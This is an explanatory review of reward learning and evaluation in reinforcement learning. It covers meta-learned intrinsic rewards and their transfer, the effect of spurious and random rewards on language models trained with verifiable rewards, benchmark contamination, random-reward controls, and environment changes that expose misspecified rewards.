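| Random ABC | 50 | three objects with unknown values | trying A and C, then choosing the better one |
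| Key-Box | 5,000 | three boxes that open only with a key | collecting the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | objects A and C swap values every 250 episodes | committing less firmly shortly before each swap |

Across 30 seeds, new agents learned faster on the learned reward than on the extrinsic reward. In Random ABC, agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best exploration strategy the researchers could write by hand. In Key-Box, agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box.

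Random ABC shows why the method maximises return over a whole lifetime. In each lifetime, A has a random value between −1 and 1, C has one between 0 and 0.5, and B is never worth more than zero. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average, while one that knows both values and picks the larger earns about 0.40. Trying A once lowers the return by 0.25 on average, but knowing both values adds about 0.15 in each later episode, or about 7 over the remaining 48. Training the reward network to maximise single-episode return would count the initial loss but not the later gain. Zheng and colleagues found that a network trained this way did worse in both ABC tasks and in Key-Box. Removing the network's access to the agent's history also generally hurt performance.

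### New actions and a new algorithm

All the transfer tests used Random ABC, and each trained new agents on the learned reward:

- **Reversed actions.** The action that used to move the agent left now moved it right, and likewise for up and down.
- **Added actions.** The agent could also move diagonally, which gave it eight actions in place of four.
- **A different algorithm.** The agents learned by Q-learning, although the reward had trained alongside actor-critic agents, the family that includes A2C.

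The reward helped the new agents in all three tests. The paper presents these results as learning curves without numerical values, so it is hard to say how much performance changed.

For comparison, Zheng and colleagues used two methods that transfer a policy. RL² uses many lifetimes to train a policy with memory that can adapt to a new task from experience. MAML looks for starting parameters from which a policy can learn a new task in a few updates. Neither has an obvious way to transfer to a new set of actions or a different learning algorithm, so the only transfer test that allowed a comparison was the one with reversed actions, where both did poorly. In the original setting, RL² did better than the learned reward at first because its policy could already navigate the grid, while the new agents started from scratch. These agents eventually reached about the same level as RL² and did better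 than MAML.

Zheng and colleagues describe the difference as knowing "what" to do versus knowing "how" to do it. Sorg's thesis had already made a similar distinction, that a goal specifies what an agent should do without having to specify how. A reward for reaching A remains useful if the controls change, while a policy of pressing "left" does not. However, each new agent has to learn how to reach A.

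The test with reversed actions is less demanding than it sounds, however. A new agent starts with random parameters, so it has not yet learned which action moves it left. If the reward depends only on where the agent goes, reversing the action labels does not change its learning problem. But RL² and MAML start with a policy already tied to the old labels. The comparison therefore shows the same difference between retraining an agent and transferring a trained one that Fu and colleagues had shown with the disabled ant.

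The test does show that the reward network had not learned to rely on the action labels. It could have, because actions are among its inputs and "left" corresponded to moving left throughout training. A network that rewarded the label would have done equally well in training, much as going right and getting the coin were indistinguishable when agents trained in CoinRun. Zheng and colleagues attribute the transfer to a reward that responds to changes in the agent's state. The network's design does not guarantee this, so the test was needed.

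The diagonal actions are a somewhat harder test because they let agents move in ways that were absent from the reward network's training. Changing the algorithm is the most relevant test, because the reward depends on the agent's history, and a Q-learning agent explores and improves differently from the agents the network trained with. The reward still helped the Q-learning agent, which is evidence that a learned reward can suit learners other than the one it was made for.

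### What the gridworld tests leave open

Zheng and colleagues tested transfer only on Random ABC, a single 5 × 5 room in which an episode lasts at most ten steps. They did not test it on their three other tasks, including Key-Box, which has more than three billion states. They tried only one new algorithm and never changed the actions and the algorithm together, so they reported four of the six possible combinations of two algorithms and three sets of actions.

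The reward learned in Non-stationary ABC might not transfer to an environment where changes come at different times. It makes agents less committed a few episodes before the objects swap values, so it reflects the timing of the swaps in training. If the swaps came every 100 episodes instead, the reward could do harm.

Fixing the parameters of these reward networks also doesn't fully freeze the reward. Zheng and colleagues fixed the network's parameters during the tests, but its memory kept changing, and so did its output for a given state. The network also received the extrinsic reward as an input, which it needs in Random ABC because nothing else reveals which object is better in a particular lifetime. It therefore adjusts its rewards using the task scores rather than defining a fixed goal. A designer who wants a reward because no extrinsic one is available couldn't use it, and its success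 in a new setting is partly due to information from the task metric.

### When the reward and the agent train together

LIRPG, an earlier method, shows why improved learning alone isn't evidence of transfer. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced LIRPG, which learns a reward and a policy together, on one task and in a single lifetime. The agent trains on the extrinsic reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward. After each policy update, LIRPG adjusts the intrinsic reward to increase the updated policy's extrinsic return.

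Adding LIRPG to A2C raised scores in all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% in nine. Part of this gain may be luck, because the researchers reported the best of 24 LIRPG settings for each game but left A2C at its defaults. A second experiment added LIRPG to PPO on five simulated robots, without tuning it for each task. The robots received their accumulated extrinsic reward every 20 steps. LIRPG improved performance on four of the five robots and worsened it on Ant.

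They also trained the robots on the intrinsic reward alone. This worked about as well as the combined reward on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward evidently contained much information about the task. But it kept changing along with the agent, and they never trained a new agent on the final version. As with the preference-based rewards that McKinney and colleagues tested, the original agent's good results don't show whether the final reward could train another agent.

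LIRPG worked with both A2C and PPO, but it learned a new reward each time, so these results don't show whether a reward learned with one algorithm would work with the other.

Simulated evolution can also produce rewards, and these depend on the environment. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) reports that scarcer food, and food that periodically moves, led to smaller rewards for movement, while too much food stopped the rewards from evolving. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. These results compare rewards that evolved under different conditions, so they don't show how a reward from one condition would work in another. They do give a reason to expect it to work less well, since each reward evolved in response to its own conditions.

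### New positions and new tasks for a robot arm

The largest of these transfer tests uses a simulated robot arm. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) treat the reward network as an agent whose action at each step is the reward it gives. They train it with PPO to make the arm's policy succeed. This avoids meta-gradients, because training doesn't require knowing how a reward changes the policy's parameters. They also mention Alet and colleagues (2020), who search over programs that compute a reward.

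During this first stage, the reward network is trained using hand-written rewards that give frequent feedback. In the test, the network receives only a sparse signal that shows whether the arm has succeeded. Each new arm policy starts from random parameters, isn't given the goal's location, and trains for 4,000 steps, or eight episodes.

The first set of tests kept the type of task the same and changed the positions. The arm had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. The reward was trained on 50 arrangements and tested on 50 new ones, and success was no lower on the new ones. New agents also did better with the learned reward than with the hand-written one, but they trained for only eight episodes, and the hand-written reward might catch up with more training.

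In the second set, the type of task changed too. The researchers trained the reward network on ten types, such as opening a door and pushing a puck, and tested it on five others, such as closing a door and pulling a lever. New agents still improved on the unfamiliar tasks, but succeeded considerably less often than on the training tasks. The researchers also tried learning an advantage function, which rates each action directly and replaces the reward in the policy update, but its performance fell in the same way.

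When a button is moved, the goal is still to press it, so a reward that had captured this goal should keep working. When the button is replaced with a lever, the reward network has to infer a goal that wasn't in its training tasks, using only occasional signals of success. A low score on the lever task shows that the network can't generalise to new goals, but it may still have learned the right goal for the tasks it trained on.

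For each learned reward, Pappalardo and colleagues trained an unusually large number of new agents, with 500 on the test arrangements of each single-type task and 2,500 on the five new types. But they used only three seeds for the reward network, so there is much less evidence about the method itself.

All of the new agents used PPO with the same hyperparameters as before, so transfer to other learners is untested. The reward network's design could make such transfer harder, because its inputs include the probability that the policy gave to its chosen action. A learner that explores differently would produce different probabilities for the same behaviour, and the network might then reward that behaviour differently.

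## Can a meaningless reward look good because of the learner?

A reward assigned by coin toss raised one language model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Someone who tested the coin-toss reward only on that model would have thought it was fairly good.

A meaningless reward can look good when the learner already has most of the skill that the task metric measures. Most of the agents in the gridworld and robot experiments began with random parameters, so any skill they had at the end came from training. A language model learns from a huge amount of text before any reinforcement learning begins, so its starting parameters may already contain most of the skill being measured. Further training can bring out this skill even if the reward has nothing to do with it.

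### Training on right and wrong answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers problems whose solutions a program can check. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The reward, given at the end of the response, is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The task metric is accuracy on a separate set of problems.

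The experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm turns their rewards rᵢ into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely and those in responses with negative advantages less likely. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

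GRPO often makes several updates on one batch of responses, and it uses clipping to keep the policy from moving too far. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. For each token, the algorithm maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a positive advantage stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and a negative one stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%.

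### A coin toss as the reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correctness check with less and less meaningful rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, and tested it on the 500-problem MATH-500 benchmark, where it scored 49.4% before this training. The figures here are from the first version (June 2025). The version published at the ICML conference in 2026 gives the same gains as the first for random and true rewards.

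| Reward | Which responses get a 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | those that match the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | those that match a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | each response with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward gives no guidance. Shao and colleagues suggest that the incorrect reward still gives some, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones and a response must contain a readable answer to match one.

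When most of the responses that the coin toss rewards are correct, so are most of the ones it penalises, and the advantages average zero. The coin toss therefore doesn't work by rewarding mostly correct responses. More generally, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that if every reward is an independent coin toss, and nothing else in training depends on the correctness check, swapping that check for any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. A designer who wanted only wrong answers would get the same distribution of trained models, so the improvement can't be evidence that the reward expresses an intention.

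Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a reward from 0.7 down to 0.001. At 0.001, about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a rewarded response, so on average one problem in each batch of 64 contributes to the update. Accuracy still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, as it did with the other nonzero probabilities, but it did not change when the probability was zero.

Most other models didn't respond this way. Llama and OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse, and the two OLMo models improved significantly only with the true reward. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. One trains on majority votes and the other on a single solved problem. Both worked on Qwen models and often failed on the rest. Many papers had tested new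 rewards mainly or only on Qwen.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Part of the gain may come from an unusual behavior of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 65% of its MATH-500 answers, it writes Python code and then predicts the code's output without running it. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. The paper gives several figures for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4). During training with the random reward, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

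Shao and colleagues produced a similar gain without any training by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. So writing more code helps or hurts a model depending on how good it is at coding.

They also tried to block the habit by rewarding only responses that did not contain the word "python". The format reward then stopped working on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward kept its whole gain on MATH-500, so code can't be the full explanation. They mention less repetitive writing as another habit that training can easily strengthen.

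The proposed explanation for why a random reward can strengthen a model's existing habits is clipping. As long as a token's probability stays within the clipping range, upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Above the range, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, so the probability tends to fall back. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the upper limit of the range is 0.024. For a token at 0.85, it would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, and over many updates the model does more of what it already did.

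The evidence that clipping explains the gain is mixed. Shao and colleagues found that a random reward raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping and gave no reliable gain without it. But when they deleted the clipping term, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. When they instead avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, accuracy stayed flat, but these runs had an eighth as many updates, which could also explain why little changed. They called the clipping explanation a conjecture in 2025 but present it as an established effect in the 2026 version.

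Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on how much clipping can change the update, and conclude that the bias from clipping is not a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's responses less varied, but they find that this is not enough to improve accuracy. This is plausible, since a model can also become more consistent by repeating wrong answers.

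### Had the model already seen the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen's training text was contaminated with the benchmark problems and their solutions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any problem in the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a more recent benchmark.

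If memorised answers produce the gain, spurious rewards should help less on newer problems. Combining this audit with the scores from Shao and colleagues gives a rough check of this. AIME is a yearly American mathematics contest, and its 2025 problems are newer than any of the models.

| Benchmark | Problems completed from the first 60% | Gain with random reward | Gain with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
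| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | between −0.4 and 4.5 | clearly higher |

The pattern fits contamination, though each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The difference between the two AIME years is stronger evidence than the difference between AIME and MATH-500, because those two benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

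For a controlled test, Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions no model can have seen before, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. True rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's ability. They conclude that spurious rewards work by helping the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this by describing a circuit through which Qwen2.5 can retrieve a memorised solution and skip the reasoning. After training on spurious rewards, the model also predicted the answers better but the problem text worse, as one would expect if it had come to rely on memory.

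Contamination can't account for every case, because Mao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards on synthetic problems too. They used short arithmetic stories and different models. The two results may be less contradictory than they look, since these gains appeared in some runs but not in others.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the 21.4-point gain may come from a starting score that was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including this one, with those in Qwen's official reports and in standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low, and in quite a few, the trained model was worse than the starting model when evaluated properly. According to *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by the research team at the chip company Graphcore, Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have started at about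 64.3% on MATH-500.

After training, the model scored 70.8% with the random reward and 78.5% with the true one. Measured from 64.3%, the gains shrink to 6.5 and 14.2 points. The coin toss then produced less than half of the true reward's gain, compared with almost three quarters before. (This assumes that the trained models' scores were not also too low.)

Wu and colleagues found a likely cause. The official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, considerably lowers the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain only restores what the model could do without the template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompts that even a meaningless one can help. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report a 19.4% improvement from prompting it with lorem ipsum placeholder text.

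A fair comparison should therefore start from the best score the model can reach through changes to the prompt and text-generation settings. Otherwise the reward gets credit for teaching the model an answer format.

### Identical coin tosses, different learners

A third explanation is the strength of the starting model. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do harm when they happen to favour wrong responses over right ones. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses, so it is harmed less and is more likely to improve. This explains why a strong model might not get worse, but it's harder to see why it would get better.

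Mao and colleagues tested whether accuracy is enough. They took two checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The earlier one is from the end of pre-training, which uses mostly web text. The later one is from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and the researchers assigned rewards at random. Both checkpoints then trained on the same stored responses and rewards, with 16 paired runs of 500 updates for each set.

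| Source of the responses | Learner | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Both learners got rewards for the same number of wrong responses, so the damage that Chen and colleagues describe can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more, and the difference has to come from the learner itself.

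These gains were uneven across runs. With the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained in total. The other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points, slightly less than the earlier checkpoint's average of 0.6. The results with the later checkpoint's responses are much more convincing, because the runs other than the best one still gained nearly 12 points on average.

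When the models wrote new responses throughout training, as in ordinary RLVR, the learner's prior training mattered even more. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, OLMo-2 gained almost nothing from true rewards (0.4 points) or random ones (0.5). After 3,896 billion tokens, true rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. At the later checkpoint from the paired experiment, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, because four of eight runs reached accuracies between 59% and 77.5%.

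In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and rewarded the responses at random. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned any mathematics from random tokens and random rewards, so it must have become better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues concede that the change could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers. That would fit the evidence about prompts and answer formats.

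*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, treats the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping could strengthen whatever the model tends to do, and contamination or strong existing skills could make those tendencies useful. Under all of them, the improvement comes from something other than the reward.

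### Why more model families are not enough

Shao and colleagues recommend testing rewards on several model families, which would have been enough in their own experiments to show that the random reward was meaningless. It may not be enough elsewhere, because Chen and colleagues report similar gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ. The QwQ result is weaker evidence that the effect extends beyond Qwen models, since QwQ comes from Qwen's developers.

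Shao and colleagues found that OLMo-2 hardly responded to spurious rewards. Mao and colleagues tested random rewards on twelve checkpoints from late in OLMo-2's training and found average changes from −11.8 to +26.8 points, with three checkpoints gaining more than 10 points on average. A tester who added one OLMo-2 checkpoint as a safeguard might therefore have seen the random reward fail or succeed, depending on the checkpoint.

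Model families also share much of their training text. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama3.1-8B could complete 17.8% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 5% of those in the newer LiveMathBench. Some endings are easy to guess, but the gap suggests that Llama had seen part of the older benchmark too. If several families have seen the same test, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent families would be.

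### Positive and negative controls

A more dependable safeguard is to measure the effects of a meaningless reward and a good reward in every learning context. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards "as diagnostic controls". In this test, the negative control is a random reward. The positive control is the task metric or, if the metric is too sparse to learn from, a reward already known to work.

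The table shows how controls can change a verdict. The gains for random and true rewards are real, but candidates A and B are invented. Without controls, a gain of 10 points counts as a pass.

| Learner | Random reward | True reward | Candidate A | Candidate B | Verdict without controls | Verdict with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.4 | 29.1 | 22 | 22 | both pass | none, since a coin toss does as well |
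| OLMo-2, 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | both fail | none, since the true reward fails too |
| OLMo-2, 3,896 billion tokens | 4.3 | 79.5 | 60 | 5 | A passes, B fails | A passes, B fails |

Without controls, A passes with two of the three learners and B with one, so B seems to suit some learners. With controls, only the last row contains any information about the candidates, and in that row B does no better than a coin toss. The positive control also keeps a tester from blaming a good reward for a learner's failure. Without it, the second row would have counted against A, although no reward could be expected to work with that learner.

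A simple score expresses the same comparison:

(candidate − random) / (true − random).

The score is 0 for a reward that does no better than a random one and 1 for a reward that does as well as the true one. Among the rewards that Shao and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority vote scores 0.74, the incorrect reward 0.35 and the format reward −0.99. The format reward's gain of 13.8 points would look impressive if the random reward's larger gain were not known. These scores are rough, because the true and random rewards are only 7.7 points apart. With 500 problems, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points before any variation between training runs. If the gap between the controls is that small, the tester should report that the context can't separate good rewards from bad ones.

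The negative control needs as many seeds as the candidate. At the OLMo-2 checkpoint where four of eight runs with random rewards succeeded, a single control run would have had an even chance of missing the effect.

The control reward also has to be uninformative. For language models, the tester can shuffle the candidate's rewards among the responses to each problem, which preserves the sizes of the advantages but breaks their connection with what the responses contain. For agents that get a reward at every step, a random number with a positive average is a poor control when the length of an episode depends on behaviour. A coin toss between 0 and 1 averages 0.5 per step, so a robot whose episode ends when it falls gets more reward by staying upright, which may be most of what the task requires. Tossing between −1 and 1 removes this incentive. The tester should also draw new random numbers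 at every step, because a fixed random value for each state is a real reward function with its own optimal policy.

Controls add few training runs to a large test, because the same controls can serve every candidate in the same context. A search with 16 candidates would need 18 sets of training runs instead of 16.

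## Which changes to the environment expose a wrong reward?

Changing the environment can expose a wrong reward only if the wrong reward and the right one favour different behaviour in the new environment.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons once. "Left" takes it to a goal with probability 1 − p, and "right" does so with probability p. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal, so the true reward is 1 for getting there. The candidate reward is 1 for pressing "left".

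"Left" is the better button under the true reward whenever p is below 0.5, but it is always the better button under the candidate reward. The table shows how often fully trained agents reach the goal.

| p | Trained on the candidate reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
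| 0.9 | 10% | 90% |

A tester who tried only the first five values of p would see the candidate reward do as well as possible in all five environments, however many algorithms and seeds they used. Testing at p = 0.6 shows that the reward is wrong, but only if the tester also trains an agent on the true reward, because without that comparison the 40% result looks like the next step in a steady decline.

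Drawing environments at random won't expose a wrong reward if the range leaves out the environments where it fails. The candidate fails at every p above 0.5 but never between 0 and 0.4. If a program draws p only from 0 to 0.4, then 59 runs without a failure correctly put a 5% upper limit on the failure rate in that range, but the limit doesn't apply to values of p outside it.

Varying p within a single training run can also hide a wrong reward. If p changes from episode to episode between 0 and 0.8, and the agent can't observe it, the average is 0.4, so pressing "left" is best under both rewards. Training separate agents at p = 0.6 and p = 0.8 would reveal the difference.

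### Kinds of change

| Change | Example | Wrong reward it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Start states | starting in a room that earlier agents avoided | one with falsely high values in rarely visited places |
| Layout | moving the goal or the walls | one that pays for a particular place or route |
| Physics | a slippery floor or a weaker leg | one that pays for movements that used to work |
| Action meanings | swapping "left" and "right" | one that pays for a particular button |
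| New objects | unfamiliar terrain | one that gives the new object an arbitrary value |
| Observations | hiding a score display | one that relies on a signal that happened to accompany success |
| Time horizon | longer episodes | one whose small payments eventually outweigh finishing the task |

Some of these changes alter which policy is best, as moving the food did for many of the experts' rewards in Hungry Thirsty. But a new start state changes only which part of the policy the tester sees, because a Markov decision process without a deadline has a policy that is optimal from every state.

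A change in episode length alone can expose a wrong reward. Suppose a reward gives 5 for finishing a task, which ends the episode, and 0.1 per step in a side room that has no exit. In episodes of 20 steps, the agent can earn at most 2 in the room, so it finishes the task. In episodes of 200 steps, it can earn up to 20 there, so it goes to the room instead.

### A wrong reward that worked in two environments

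In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) investigated what a learned reward was computing. Their gridworld, CoinFlipGoal, is an 11 × 11 greyscale image with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network on an expert's behaviour to predict this reward from the images before and after each step.

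Michaud and colleagues then measured how strongly each pixel affected the network's output, and found that the network relied mainly on the image after the step. Computing the true reward requires both images, because the agent hides the goal when standing on it. They guessed that the network output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was.

Hand-made images supported this guess. With the goal deleted, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals and the agent standing on one of them, the output was close to 0, and with many goals it was negative.

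They also trained PPO agents in a second environment, TwoGoals, which has a goal in both corners. The learned reward there is about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, while the true reward is 1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere. Yet in both environments, agents trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. The second goal changed the learned reward's values without changing the best behaviour, probably because each visible goal lowers the network's output, so covering a goal still raises the output.

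Michaud and colleagues describe an environment that would expose this reward, but they did not run the experiment. In the original environment, the agent could make a goal disappear only by standing on it. The new environment contains an object that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. With no goal visible, the learned reward is high, so an agent trained on it would head for the object and earn a true return of 0.

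A tester probably wouldn't think of a goal-destroying object without first knowing what the network computed, so inspecting a reward can suggest which environments to try. Inspection can't replace training agents in those environments, because on its own it would have made the large change in output in TwoGoals look like a failure.

Michaud and colleagues similarly found that the learned reward in the Atari game Seaquest depended mostly on a convenient signal, the score display. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead. The table shows the true scores of PPO agents trained with and without the display, with the ratio between the two scores in the last column.

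| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Hiding the display in Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier, and agents trained on it scored 24% lower. But hiding the display also lowered the scores of agents trained on the true reward, by 47%, so the drop isn't evidence against the learned reward. The table gives one score per case, without a spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

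### Rewards that depend on the old physics

The candidate in the button example pays for an action that used to lead to the goal. Fu and colleagues explain how a learned reward can acquire the same fault through shaping. Potential-based shaping is harmless when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) uses the state that the agent actually reaches. But suppose the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, in an environment where action a in state s always leads to T(s, a). The reward can then take the form

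r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

If the physics changes, the agent ends up somewhere else, but the formula still contains the value of the old destination. New agents may then get a bonus for following a route that no longer works.

Fu and colleagues tested learned rewards in a maze where the agent had to go left around a wall during reward learning and right around it in the test. Only AIRL rewards that depended on the state alone consistently led new agents to the goal. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. In a smaller test with 16 states and randomly redrawn transitions, the state-only reward still produced optimal behaviour, while the reward that also depended on the action produced behaviour only slightly better than random.

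They also prove that a state-only reward with the right optimal policy in one environment equals the true reward up to a constant, so it favours the right behaviour under any physics. Their proof uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied actions. The result has two conditions. First, the true reward must also depend only on the state, which rules out common terms such as a penalty for large movements. Second, chains of links must join every state to every other, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

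*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) presents a method that lets the reward depend on actions. The method first compresses states and actions into a representation that contains as little information about the physics as possible. On four simulated robot tasks with changed physics, agents trained on its rewards earned higher returns than those trained on rewards from earlier methods.

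*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports successful retraining in the environments that Fu and colleagues used, both when the agent's body changed and when its surroundings did. But *f-IRL* reports being unable to reproduce the published AIRL performance. For the disabled ant, it uses the original figure instead, so the repeated figure is not independent confirmation.

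### Things the designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that meets terrain its designer had not thought of. The designer expects dirt and grass, and in one version of the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also contain 5% lava. The robot evaluates terrain from sensor readings, and the designer fitted the reward only to dirt and grass, so the reward for lava is arbitrary and the robot may drive through it.

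Testing on more maps of dirt and grass can't reveal this problem, because the value of lava makes no difference there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build their method on this fact. They treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and assume that

P(written reward | true reward, M) ∝ exp(β × V),

where M is the environment the designer had in mind, V is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in M, and β measures how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. A true reward that penalises lava then explains the designer's choice as well as one that doesn't, since neither affects behaviour in M. The robot samples several possible true rewards and plans for the worst of them.

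Another experiment changed the robot's observations. Two sensors agree about every kind of terrain during training, but at test time one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training. With the paper's method, the robot prefers a target on which both sensors agree.

In both cases, the robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. All the methods did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example.

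### Searching for the environment where a reward fails

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same model of the designer to choose new test environments. Their program infers which true rewards are compatible with the rewards written so far. It then proposes the environment that should reduce the uncertainty most, and the designer writes a reward that works there. The expected reduction is

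I(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | the designer's answer in M)],

where w stands for the weights of the true reward and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the button example, suppose the two rewards are equally likely to be the true one. An environment with p = 0.3 provides no information because both rewards favour "left". An environment with p = 0.6 provides one bit, which settles the question if the designer makes no mistakes.

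He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms, such as speed, control effort and distance from other cars. They compared their search with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most difficult ones, in which cars and cones are closest.

With simulated designers, the search led to better rewards than either alternative. In one revealing environment, the current reward made the car crash on a road with only two other cars. The most difficult environments had dense traffic but tended to be repetitive, and earlier versions of the reward had probably already dealt with their problems. A tester who only makes the environment harder may therefore learn little about the reward.

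They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Rewards designed with the search led the car to break the fewest of seven driving rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. But in some of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke no rule. In several of these, it only narrowly avoided a collision. A search for rule violations alone would have missed these cases.

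The method searches only the environments it is given, so it would not find the lava problem if no map contained lava. It also takes a lot of computation, because each round solves a planning problem for every combination of possible reward and candidate environment. With 100 of each, that is 10,000 problems. This is feasible with a fast planner and a simple car, but He and Dragan call a direct version with reinforcement learning intractable.

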